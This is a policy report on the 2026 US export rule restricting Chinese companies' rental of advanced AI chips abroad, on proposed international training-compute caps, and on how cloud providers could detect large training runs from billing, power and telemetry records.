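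Congress was considering a more direct approach. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January, would let BIS license remote access itself. On 12 November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that this bill or a similar one would likely move forward. Three weeks later, in *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) still described it as upcoming legislation.

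### How the rule came about

BIS normally drafts chip rules and then asks other departments for comments. This time, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its publication. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this "unprecedented" and took it as a sign that the White House had forced the Commerce Department to publish it. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce had obstructed action on Megaspeed for months.

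Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for looser export controls before the rule appeared.

BIS issued the 132-page document as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule in response.

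### What needs a licence

The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. It applies to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within a foreign country. A company needs a licence for any of these if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. Group D:5 consists of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

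The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and the data centre can be in any foreign country. Johnson, however, places the targeted data centres in the embargoed countries. A data centre in Norway that rents 1,000 H100s to Alibaba is covered, and one in Malaysia that rents them to a Norwegian company is not, although it might need a licence for another reason.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the control also covers servers containing the chips, along with related software and technology. Export regulations usually exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of controlled American content. That exemption does not apply here, so a server maker in Taiwan cannot avoid the rule by putting American chips into its own machines.

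AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but the licence is for sending the chips somewhere or changing what they are used for. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS has substantially narrowed but not abandoned its 2009 position on cloud computing. BIS still regulates renting only through the hardware, whereas the Remote Access Security Act would let it regulate the service directly.

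### The threshold in chips

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so a data centre would need 759 of them to exceed the 12,000,000 threshold. A server normally holds eight, so that would take 95 servers, which would draw about one megawatt. Perkins Coie equated an earlier limit of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which similarly implies about 760 chips for 12,000,000 TPP.

Reaching the threshold takes far fewer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In a 72-chip rack with a peak speed of 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, each chip performs 2,500 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of 40,000. The threshold is exactly 300 of these chips, or slightly more than four racks, which would cost about $13 million at the price Indosat paid. The number could be lower for some chip models, because regulators use the highest TPP a chip reaches at any bit length, and newer chips can be especially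 fast at 4-bit arithmetic.

INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta are almost eight times this limit. At 40 percent utilisation, 300 Blackwell chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the threshold is far below what a developer needs to train one of the largest models. The rule is also meant to restrict running advanced models, for which a few hundred chips can be useful.

The low threshold also makes the rule hard to avoid by splitting up a large rental. A customer who wanted the 36,000 chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia would have to rent 300 from each of 120 data centres to get them without anyone needing a licence under § 744.24. A reporting threshold near 10^26 operations would be much easier to avoid, because a developer could stay below it by dividing a run among two or three providers.

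BIS also anticipated that an operator might divide the chips among its own buildings. The threshold applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites with 500 H100s each for Chinese customers would together exceed the limit. The test may be harder to apply when the customer makes the connection itself, by training one model on machines from two unrelated operators, because the operators might not know about each other.

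Whether rentals exceed the threshold also depends on how officials add up different customers' use. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in others. If three unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 300 H100s in the same data centre, each is below the threshold, but their combined 900 chips are above it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how BIS aggregates computing power, and suggests operators consider keeping the machines they rent to Chinese customers separate from the rest.

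### Which customers count as Chinese

The rule follows a company's chain of ownership up to its ultimate parent. The 2024 proposal asked for the names of the individuals who owned or controlled a customer, so Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, might have answered truthfully without naming Alibaba. Under the 2026 rule, Apex's rental would fall under the licence requirement simply because Alibaba has its headquarters in China. Renting through a reseller would not avoid the requirement, because the rule covers both direct and indirect access.

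A test based on headquarters has its own weaknesses. A Chinese founder might move a start-up's headquarters and parent company to Singapore while leaving most of its engineers in Shanghai. Officials could argue that the real headquarters was still in Shanghai, but the operator of a data centre would struggle to tell this from registration papers.

BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the embargoed countries owns or controls part of them, even through other companies. But the licence requirement depends on the location of the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent. A Chinese investor's one-third stake in a Singapore customer, for example, does not by itself make the customer's ultimate parent Chinese.

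### Knowledge and later changes of use

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning in this rule as in the 2024 proposal, so an exporter cannot escape the rule by deliberately avoiding the facts. Only what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction counts. If a Malaysian operator orders 5,000 chips and has already signed a contract with ByteDance, the exporter would take a serious risk by not asking who the customer is. If the operator has no customers yet, the exporter may honestly be unable to predict who will use the chips.

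BIS therefore also requires a licence when the use changes after delivery. Suppose the operator rents its chips to a Malaysian bank, and the bank leaves after a year. The operator would need a licence before renting more than 12,000,000 TPP of that capacity to ByteDance, even if the chips stayed in the same racks. Under export law, the new use is an in-country transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies whether or not the company holding the chips was party to the original export.

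The operator can find out who its customers are much more easily than the exporter can, but American officials have less power over the operator. They can prosecute a server maker in California more easily than they can collect a fine from a data centre in Johor. Their strongest threat is probably to cut off the supply of chips, which a data centre needs to grow.

### Existing rentals and the 90-day deadline

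Data centres that were providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This suggests that BIS intends to restrict their access to new chips, although it also plans to consider adding foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List.

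It is less clear how the law applied to these data centres before November. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing licence requirement for chips supplied "for" companies headquartered in China. If a Malaysian operator bought chips for a particular Chinese tenant, one could argue that the chips were "for" that tenant and needed a licence all along. Most lawyers had understood renting to be legal, and Morrison Foerster disputes some of what BIS wrote about the earlier arrangements. An operator applying for a licence may therefore worry that it is giving officials evidence of a past violation.

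Hardware in transit has an earlier deadline. According to AIAIAI.FYI, qualifying shipments that were already on their way on 19 November can go ahead if they are completed by 21 December 2026.

### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show their users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exception matters a lot to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on recommending videos and products.

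To rely on the exception, a data centre has to know what its customer is doing with the chips. The same chips can train a recommender system or a language model, and cloud companies told the Commerce Department in 2024 that they cannot see what customers run. A provider could put a restriction in the contract and look for suspicious patterns of use, but it would mostly have to trust the customer's description, and a customer planning a forbidden training run would have a reason to call it a recommender system.

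### Five countries with stricter rules

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement applies regardless of who will rent the computing power, even if a data centre has only local customers. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

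Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in these countries without this licence if certain reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster says whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. The reports could help officials track American companies' chips in the region, which would be useful against smuggling. But they cover deliveries of hardware, so they cannot show what a developer later trained on it.

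The exemption covers only the licence requirement for the five countries. An American cloud company could bring chips into Malaysia for its ordinary business without a licence, but § 744.24 would still apply if it knew it would rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to ByteDance.

BIS might also penalise governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from their countries or making it harder for them to buy chips. Malaysia has already cooperated in the Megaspeed case. Its authorities advised data centres not to host or serve the seven companies the United States had blacklisted, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

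The same rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of closed models. That control used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, so BIS removed a measure of training from the export regulations while adding a measure of rented capacity.

### Chips that never left the United States

The rule does not cover chips that have stayed in the United States. A licence is needed only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. An American cloud company that installs chips in Virginia and rents them to a customer in Shanghai does none of these things. BIS describes the licence requirement as applying to data centres "wherever located", which could be read to include American ones, but its summary describes the control as applying to "overseas data centers".

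Nvidia has many of its chips made in Taiwan, but importing them into the United States is not a reexport, because a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. The 90-day deadline refers to "any data center", but the threatened penalty is export restrictions, which would not stop an American data centre from buying chips in the United States.

Nanos and colleagues, writing after the rule took effect, also conclude that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Chinese developers can therefore rent chips in Virginia under easier conditions than in Malaysia. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers identify these customers and report their largest training runs, but it never became a final rule.

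### Permission instead of notification

Under the 2024 proposal, a foreign customer could train a model of any size as long as the provider reported it. The 2026 rule requires permission in advance, but for a much narrower group of customers.

| | 2024 proposal | 2026 rule, § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | US cloud providers, and foreign resellers through them | Chip exporters, and owners or operators of foreign data centres |
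| Customers covered | All foreign persons | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5 |
| Trigger | Opening an account; training a large AI model | More than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power |
| What has to happen | The provider identifies the customer and reports the training run | The company obtains a licence |
| Chips in the United States | Covered | Not covered |
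| Status in December 2026 | Not in force | In force |

The 2026 threshold applies to the computing capacity a customer rents, regardless of how long the customer uses it or for what purpose. Renting 800 H100s for one afternoon to run a chatbot exceeds the threshold, while renting 700 for a year does not, although the 700 chips perform far more operations. Limiting capacity is a reasonable way for an export official to restrict a rival's computing power, and it is easy to check by counting machines. An inspector enforcing a training cap would also need to know how long the chips were in use and whether they were training a single model.

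Licences could provide some of that information, because BIS can attach conditions to them, as it already does for chips licensed for sale to China. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that exporters must require the recipients of those chips to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS could use similar conditions to require foreign data centres to record chip-hours or report large training runs.

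That would only work if data centres applied for licences and BIS granted them. If operators drop their Chinese customers because applying seems too slow or risky, there will be no licence to attach such conditions to. Officials will have prevented the rental, but they will learn nothing about the training run if the developer moves it to another country or back to China.

### Criticism of the rule

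The industry's most immediate complaint will probably be about cost. The Korean outlet Chosun Biz reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders, and banks put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. This total combines delays with cancellations, so the permanent loss cannot be calculated from it, and some of the business may return once companies know whether they can get licences.

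Before he resigned, Jensen Huang argued that American companies should compete abroad to hold back their Chinese rivals. Egan and Heim also feared that a broad ban would drive Chinese developers to other suppliers, and the 2026 rule is much stricter than the licensing they recommended.

BIS answers that remote access should not be a way around restrictions that already apply to physical shipments. Egan and Heim's argument is also less persuasive for companies like Megaspeed than for American clouds. They wanted to preserve the power to watch a customer and cut it off, but the American government had little of that power over a Singapore company's servers in Malaysia. Chinese chips are also weaker replacements, since Huawei's Ascend 910C has less than a third of a Blackwell chip's TPP. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories may train models at home and use foreign data centres mainly to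 run them.

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The warning may discourage some governments and companies from cooperating with American officials, especially where China is an important trading partner.

Other critics think the rule leaves larger gaps. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones would damage American interests. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. It bases this partly on trade data, in which China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Much of that difference arises because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it was first shipped, and the category also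 includes ordinary servers. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average price of roughly $350,000 to $450,000, which is better evidence that many of them contain AI chips.

If the estimate is roughly right, smuggling gives Chinese developers far more computing power than the rentals that journalists have documented. The rule's new licences for Southeast Asia may make smuggling harder, but its limits on renting give developers a stronger reason to buy smuggled chips. A developer that trains on smuggled chips in its own data centre has no cloud provider to check its identity or record its chip-hours.

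## International training caps and the thresholds they would have to detect

The 2026 rule restricts how much capacity Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres, but not how much computation anyone may use to train one model. No governments have agreed on such a training cap, but researchers have drafted several, and we can use two drafts from 2025 to work out what cloud records would have to reveal. Under the stricter draft, a customer who rented 1,000 H100s could break the cap within a month.

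### A ban above 10^24 operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), building it with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to prevent this, with the United States and China in the lead. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

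The treaty would treat training runs differently according to their total FLOP:

- Below 10^22, anyone could train a model without asking permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval in advance, and inspectors could monitor the run.
- Above 10^24, nobody could train a model without a special exception.
- Developers could train models that existed before the treaty further, but with no more than 10^23.

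To get approval, the developer's government would submit all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and both would have to agree in writing. The treaty's technical body could later ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause. It could also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

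MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, so the drafters chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP, well below the largest existing runs. Training at that limit costs around a million dollars. Two openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used about four and five times as much computation. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models under the agreement. A higher cap would be easier to enforce, because 100,000 chips are much easier to notice than 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight.

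Cloud providers would play only a small part in enforcing the treaty. Governments would register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility, where inspectors would monitor the chips directly. Customers, including those in countries outside the treaty, could still rent these chips, because the inspectors would see any forbidden training regardless of who ordered it. Scher and colleagues mention oversight through cloud companies, which Heim and colleagues proposed, among the steps governments could take now to prepare for a treaty. Customer checks would therefore matter most before inspectors were in place.

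### A pause that relies on cloud companies

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives cloud companies more responsibilities. It describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of laws and technical controls that governments could use to stop training above a certain size. The paper does not fix that size, but it mentions 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, and a cluster speed of 10^20 FLOP/s as examples of limits that would trigger closer scrutiny.

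*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and lists this one as a strict limit of 10^25. Koopmanschap helped write both papers, so the list may reflect what the authors intended. Two other proposals on the list set limits of 10^27, a thousand times MIRI's.

Under the Pause Button, a provider would verify any customer who wanted more than a set amount of computing power, record what AI project it was for, and confirm that the project complied with safety rules. The provider would also log the customer's use, refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified customers, and report suspicious activity. Regulators would inspect the records and logs. Unlike the duties in the 2024 proposal, these would apply to domestic customers as well as foreign ones.

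A worldwide chip registry and limits built into the chips would supplement the provider's records. A developer might still get round a limit on individual chips by splitting a large run into many small ones. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined, seven include on-site inspectors and only two include customer checks by cloud providers.

### What detection would require

Cloud records could enforce a cap by themselves only if they met four requirements:

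- They would have to cover every developer, whatever its nationality and whether it rented its chips or owned them.
- They would have to establish the total FLOP that went into each model, including work at other providers, and separate it from the customer's other computing.
- Officials would have to receive notice before a run crossed the limit.
- Other governments would have to be able to check the evidence, since a government might conceal a run in its own country.

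A lower cap makes it harder to cover every developer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings housing only 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but a developer with about 1,000 could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as the threshold falls.

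The total also depends on the number format. MIRI's treaty would count the operations a developer performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever was higher, so an 8-bit operation would count in full. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 20 days and achieves 40 percent utilisation. The run would total about 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, which is within the cap, or 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP with 8-bit numbers, which exceeds it.

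A provider could rule out a violation only for its smaller customers. Even at its full 8-bit speed without sparsity, an H100 would need about 140,000 hours to reach the cap of 10^24 operations, which is equivalent to about 200 H100s running for a month. A customer who used fewer chip-hours could not have exceeded the cap with that provider alone. Officials would have to look more closely at all larger customers, including companies that only run chatbots.

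At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in just under three days. A warning at 80 percent of the cap, as Egan and Heim suggest, would leave officials about 14 hours to respond. If the provider had 15 days to report, as under the 2024 proposal, the run could reach five times the cap before the report was due.

More recent proposals for auditing cloud companies could also detect violations too late. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that providers estimate how much computation each customer uses and report it to the Bureau of Industry and Security every six months. They think such methods could later help monitor an international agreement. Half-yearly reports could expose a violation, but by then the developer might have had the model for months.

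MIRI's treaty deals with timing by requiring approval at 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the cap. Since 10,000 H100s reach that threshold in about 42 minutes, a running count of the compute used would be useless as a warning. The developer would have to declare the run before it started, and the provider would have to check for a permit before granting access to the chips.

Invoices are also weak evidence for a rival government, which has no way of knowing whether they are complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a stronger method. An outside verifier would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. This could expose undeclared work in a known data centre but would not help find undeclared data centres.

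### Comparing reporting, licensing and cap thresholds

About 760 H100s are enough to exceed the 2026 rule's capacity threshold. At 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, their daily output is:

**760 × 989.4 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP**

The table applies this figure to the thresholds in the different schemes.

| Threshold | What it applies to | Consequence | When 760 H100s reach it |
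|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty, 10^22 FLOP | A training run | Approval and monitoring | After about 9 hours |
| MIRI's treaty, 10^23 FLOP | Further training of an existing model | Prohibition | After about 4 days |
| MIRI's treaty, 10^24 FLOP | A training run | Prohibition | On the 39th day |
| Pause Button, 10^25 FLOP (example) | A training run | Closer scrutiny | After about 385 days |
| Order 14110 (revoked), 10^26 FLOP and a cluster speed of 10^20 FLOP/s | A foreign cloud customer's training run | Report | FLOP after more than ten years, cluster speed never |
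| 2026 rule, 12,000,000 TPP | Capacity for companies based in embargoed countries | Licence | Immediately |

**A provider that reported only runs above 10^26 FLOP would miss runs up to 100 times larger than a 10^24 FLOP cap allows.** It would not have reported a customer training DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta could pass 10^24 FLOP in about five days without triggering a report. A developer could also train 20 models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, all over the cap, without any run coming near the reporting threshold.

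Lowering the reporting threshold to 10^24 would still miss runs that a developer split between accounts. The threshold would have to be far below the cap to catch the pieces, so officials would receive many more reports. MIRI's price for a 10^24 run implies that a 10^22 run costs about $10,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

The 2026 rule's threshold would let a Chinese customer rent 500 H100s without a licence and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 58 days. MIRI's limit for unmonitored chips is 16 H100s, 47 times lower than the rule's. Under the assumptions in the table, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation. Either period would make a violation impractical on one such cluster, though MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not reliably find every group of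 chips just above this limit.

### Better algorithms make a fixed cap less protective

The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. They cap training FLOP instead because developers can estimate it before training starts, and models trained with more FLOP tend to be more capable. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a cap works only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the cap are not dangerous. Barnett, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, expects better algorithms to undermine both conditions.

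Researchers broadly agree that developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, but their estimates of the rate vary enormously:

- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of a threefold reduction a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year.
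- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of ten times, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 times for models released between 2023 and 2025, depending on how one averages the data.

Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, developers could train an equally capable model within a 10^24 FLOP cap in about four years. A tenfold annual reduction would shorten that to two years, and a sixtyfold one to less than 14 months. The treaty's negotiators would not know which rate to plan for.

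A cap might slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the measured gains depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes one of the paper's comparisons, in which the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If newer methods also work best in very large runs, developers held below 10^24 FLOP would lose some of the benefit. But the researchers ran experiments only up to 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated from there to 10^23.

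Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress comes from better training data, which a FLOP limit does not restrict. Some of that data comes from other models. Developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities and took about 3 percent of the computation. MIRI's treaty would allow continued use of dozens of models trained above the cap, and developers might distil them into new models trained below it.

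Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI training much more efficient. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could also lower the FLOP limits immediately for 30 days. But a lower cap means more customers to check. If efficiency improved tenfold a year for two years, negotiators would have to reduce the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP to keep the same protection. That much computation takes about 7,000 H100-hours, or ten H100s running for a month.

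### Training after the main run

Developers usually continue to train a model after its main run, for example on problems whose answers a computer can check. This stage, called post-training, has become a larger source of progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 in 2025 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI also found that the reasoning models developed this way were as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some benchmarks.

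MIRI's treaty counts post-training as training and sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for models that already exist. That limit may still allow important changes. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation in its main run. For a model the size of gpt-oss-120B, 1 percent would be 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half the limit. The treaty's definitions also do not specify whether several rounds of post-training on the same model count together.

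A cloud provider would have trouble applying this limit because it depends on whether the customer started with an existing model. Suppose two customers each use 5 × 10^23 FLOP. One trains a new model from scratch, which the treaty would allow with approval. The other downloads DeepSeek-R1 and trains it further, using five times the permitted amount. The provider would bill them the same if they rented the same chips for the same time.

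### Running models on a large scale

People can also get more out of a finished model without further training by using more computation for inference, which means running the model. The model can then work longer on each problem, or make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists heavy inference among four ways to obtain leading capabilities while staying below a training threshold. The others are adapting a smaller model, expanding an existing model and reusing parts of existing models. The paper finds that every existing threshold regime counts training computation and none imposes a duty on inference.

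*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance, since developers can trade it off against training. This recommendation would be hard to turn into a cap. Someone can add up a training run's operations once it ends, but users may run a model for years and can decide at any time to use more compute on a difficult problem.

MIRI's draft mostly does not restrict inference. MIRI wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement is more than a year old, and models now contribute more to AI development. Epoch AI reports that programmers working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier, and considers this a sign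 that AI is helping them.

If a model could do AI research by itself, limiting training would no longer be enough. Barnett points out that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments would then have to monitor even small clusters and check what the models on them were doing.

Inference is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. As more customers rent thousands of chips just to run models, a large bill becomes a weaker sign of training, and a provider would have to investigate more lawful customers to find one breaking a cap.

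## What a cloud provider can tell about a customer's training run

A cloud provider can usually work out how much computing power a customer could have used, but it has much more trouble finding out what the customer used it for. Providers do not normally read customers' code or data, so they rely on the records they keep for billing and running their machines.

In 2024 Heim and colleagues surveyed these records, using providers' privacy policies and interviews with six companies. The table lists the main ones and how each could help estimate the total FLOP of a training run.

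| Record | Did providers have it in 2024? | Use in estimating total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours billed | Yes | Sets an upper limit |
| Network layout | Yes | Shows which machines could have worked together |
| Traffic between machines | Yes | Shows which machines probably did work together |
| Power draw | Yes | Gives a rough indication |
| Activity of each chip's processor and memory | Some did | Narrows the estimate |
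| Data moved in and out of the data centre | Yes | Suggests whether outside machines took part |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Would allow a direct calculation |

### From chip-hours to total FLOP

The provider's most reliable figure comes from the customer's bill, because chip-hours multiplied by peak speed give an upper limit on the customer's computation. For 1,000 H100s rented for 30 days, that limit is about 5.1 × 10^24 operations with 8-bit numbers and no sparsity. This is five times the figure for 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation.

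Readings from the chips can narrow this range. Chips contain counters that record, for example, how many instructions they have executed, although the provider may need the manufacturer's software to read the counters. Heim and colleagues point out that even an accurate count is only an upper limit on the operations used in a training run, because some of those counted may have been for other work.

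Power draw looks like a good check on the total, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how much an inspector could learn from a power meter if the operator of the machines wanted to hide some of the computation. They started from a simple relationship:

**energy used = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead**

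The meter measures only the energy used. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator can change. The overhead also varies, for instance with cooling. Many operations that each use little energy can therefore use as much in total as a smaller number that each use more.

The researchers calculated the most hidden work that a power reading could fail to rule out, assuming the operator had really done the work it declared. On Nvidia's A100 chips, this upper bound was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. It can exceed one because the hidden work might use a faster format. The bound was cautious, but the researchers also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity. The strictest additional checks, which included rerunning the declared work, lowered the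 bound to 0.059.

If these ratios held for 1,000 A100s running for 30 days on a job declared as using 16-bit numbers, the power reading alone could leave up to 9.4 × 10^23 operations unexplained, nearly the whole 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty. Even with the strictest checks, the gap would be about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, almost five times the level at which the treaty would require approval. Power readings are more useful for identifying the kind of work the chips are doing.

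### How training differs from other computing

Training a model across many chips usually follows a regular rhythm. The chips compute together, pause to exchange corrections to the model's parameters, and start again, typically about once a second. Power draw and network traffic rise and fall with this cycle. Inference, which runs data through the model without correcting its parameters, is less regular because it depends on when users send requests. Heim and colleagues also expected a large training run to keep its chips evenly busy and exchange little data with the internet.

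A provider cannot reliably recognise training from a single measure of how hard the chips are working. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the same range as training. A chatbot reading a long prompt can look especially similar to training, because the chip processes many words at once. The number format is not a reliable sign either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that developers have trained large language models with 8-bit numbers, although people sometimes assume that training requires more precise ones.

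Researchers therefore train classifiers, programs that learn to recognise types of work from labelled examples. The best evidence that Heim and colleagues could cite in 2024 included a classifier, trained on more than 3,000 workloads, that was 95 percent accurate at telling apart AI workloads of ten different designs. But researchers had mostly run the workloads in such datasets themselves, on only a few types of hardware. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

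### Experiments with classifiers in 2026

The experiment by Rahman and Tajdari comes closest to a cloud provider's situation. They took nine readings from each chip every second, including its power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

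The classifier correctly classified 98.2 percent of the 30-second periods it examined. It missed 1.1 percent of the training and mistook 3.06 percent of the other work for training. It also worked on chip models that were new to it, as long as it had learned from a variety of others.

Nearly half of the training runs were disguised as something else. Over five rounds, the researchers invented 20 kinds of disguise and retrained the classifier to detect them. It then caught every kind included in its training data. When they withheld one kind from the training data, the classifier caught that kind 92 percent of the time on average, but only 43 percent in the hardest case. They designed the hardest disguises with full knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked, which a real customer might not have.

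Disguised runs that used several chips were easier to detect, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of them even when the disguise was new. This is encouraging because any run near a training cap needs many chips. However, the experiments used at most eight chips, and none included a service answering many users at once, which is probably the most common reason to rent many chips for inference.

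The results also depend on accurate readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer cannot tamper with the readings because the provider controls the underlying system software. A customer who rents a bare-metal server may control more of that software, so the provider would need another way to protect them.

A provider could measure a chip's electricity supply from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

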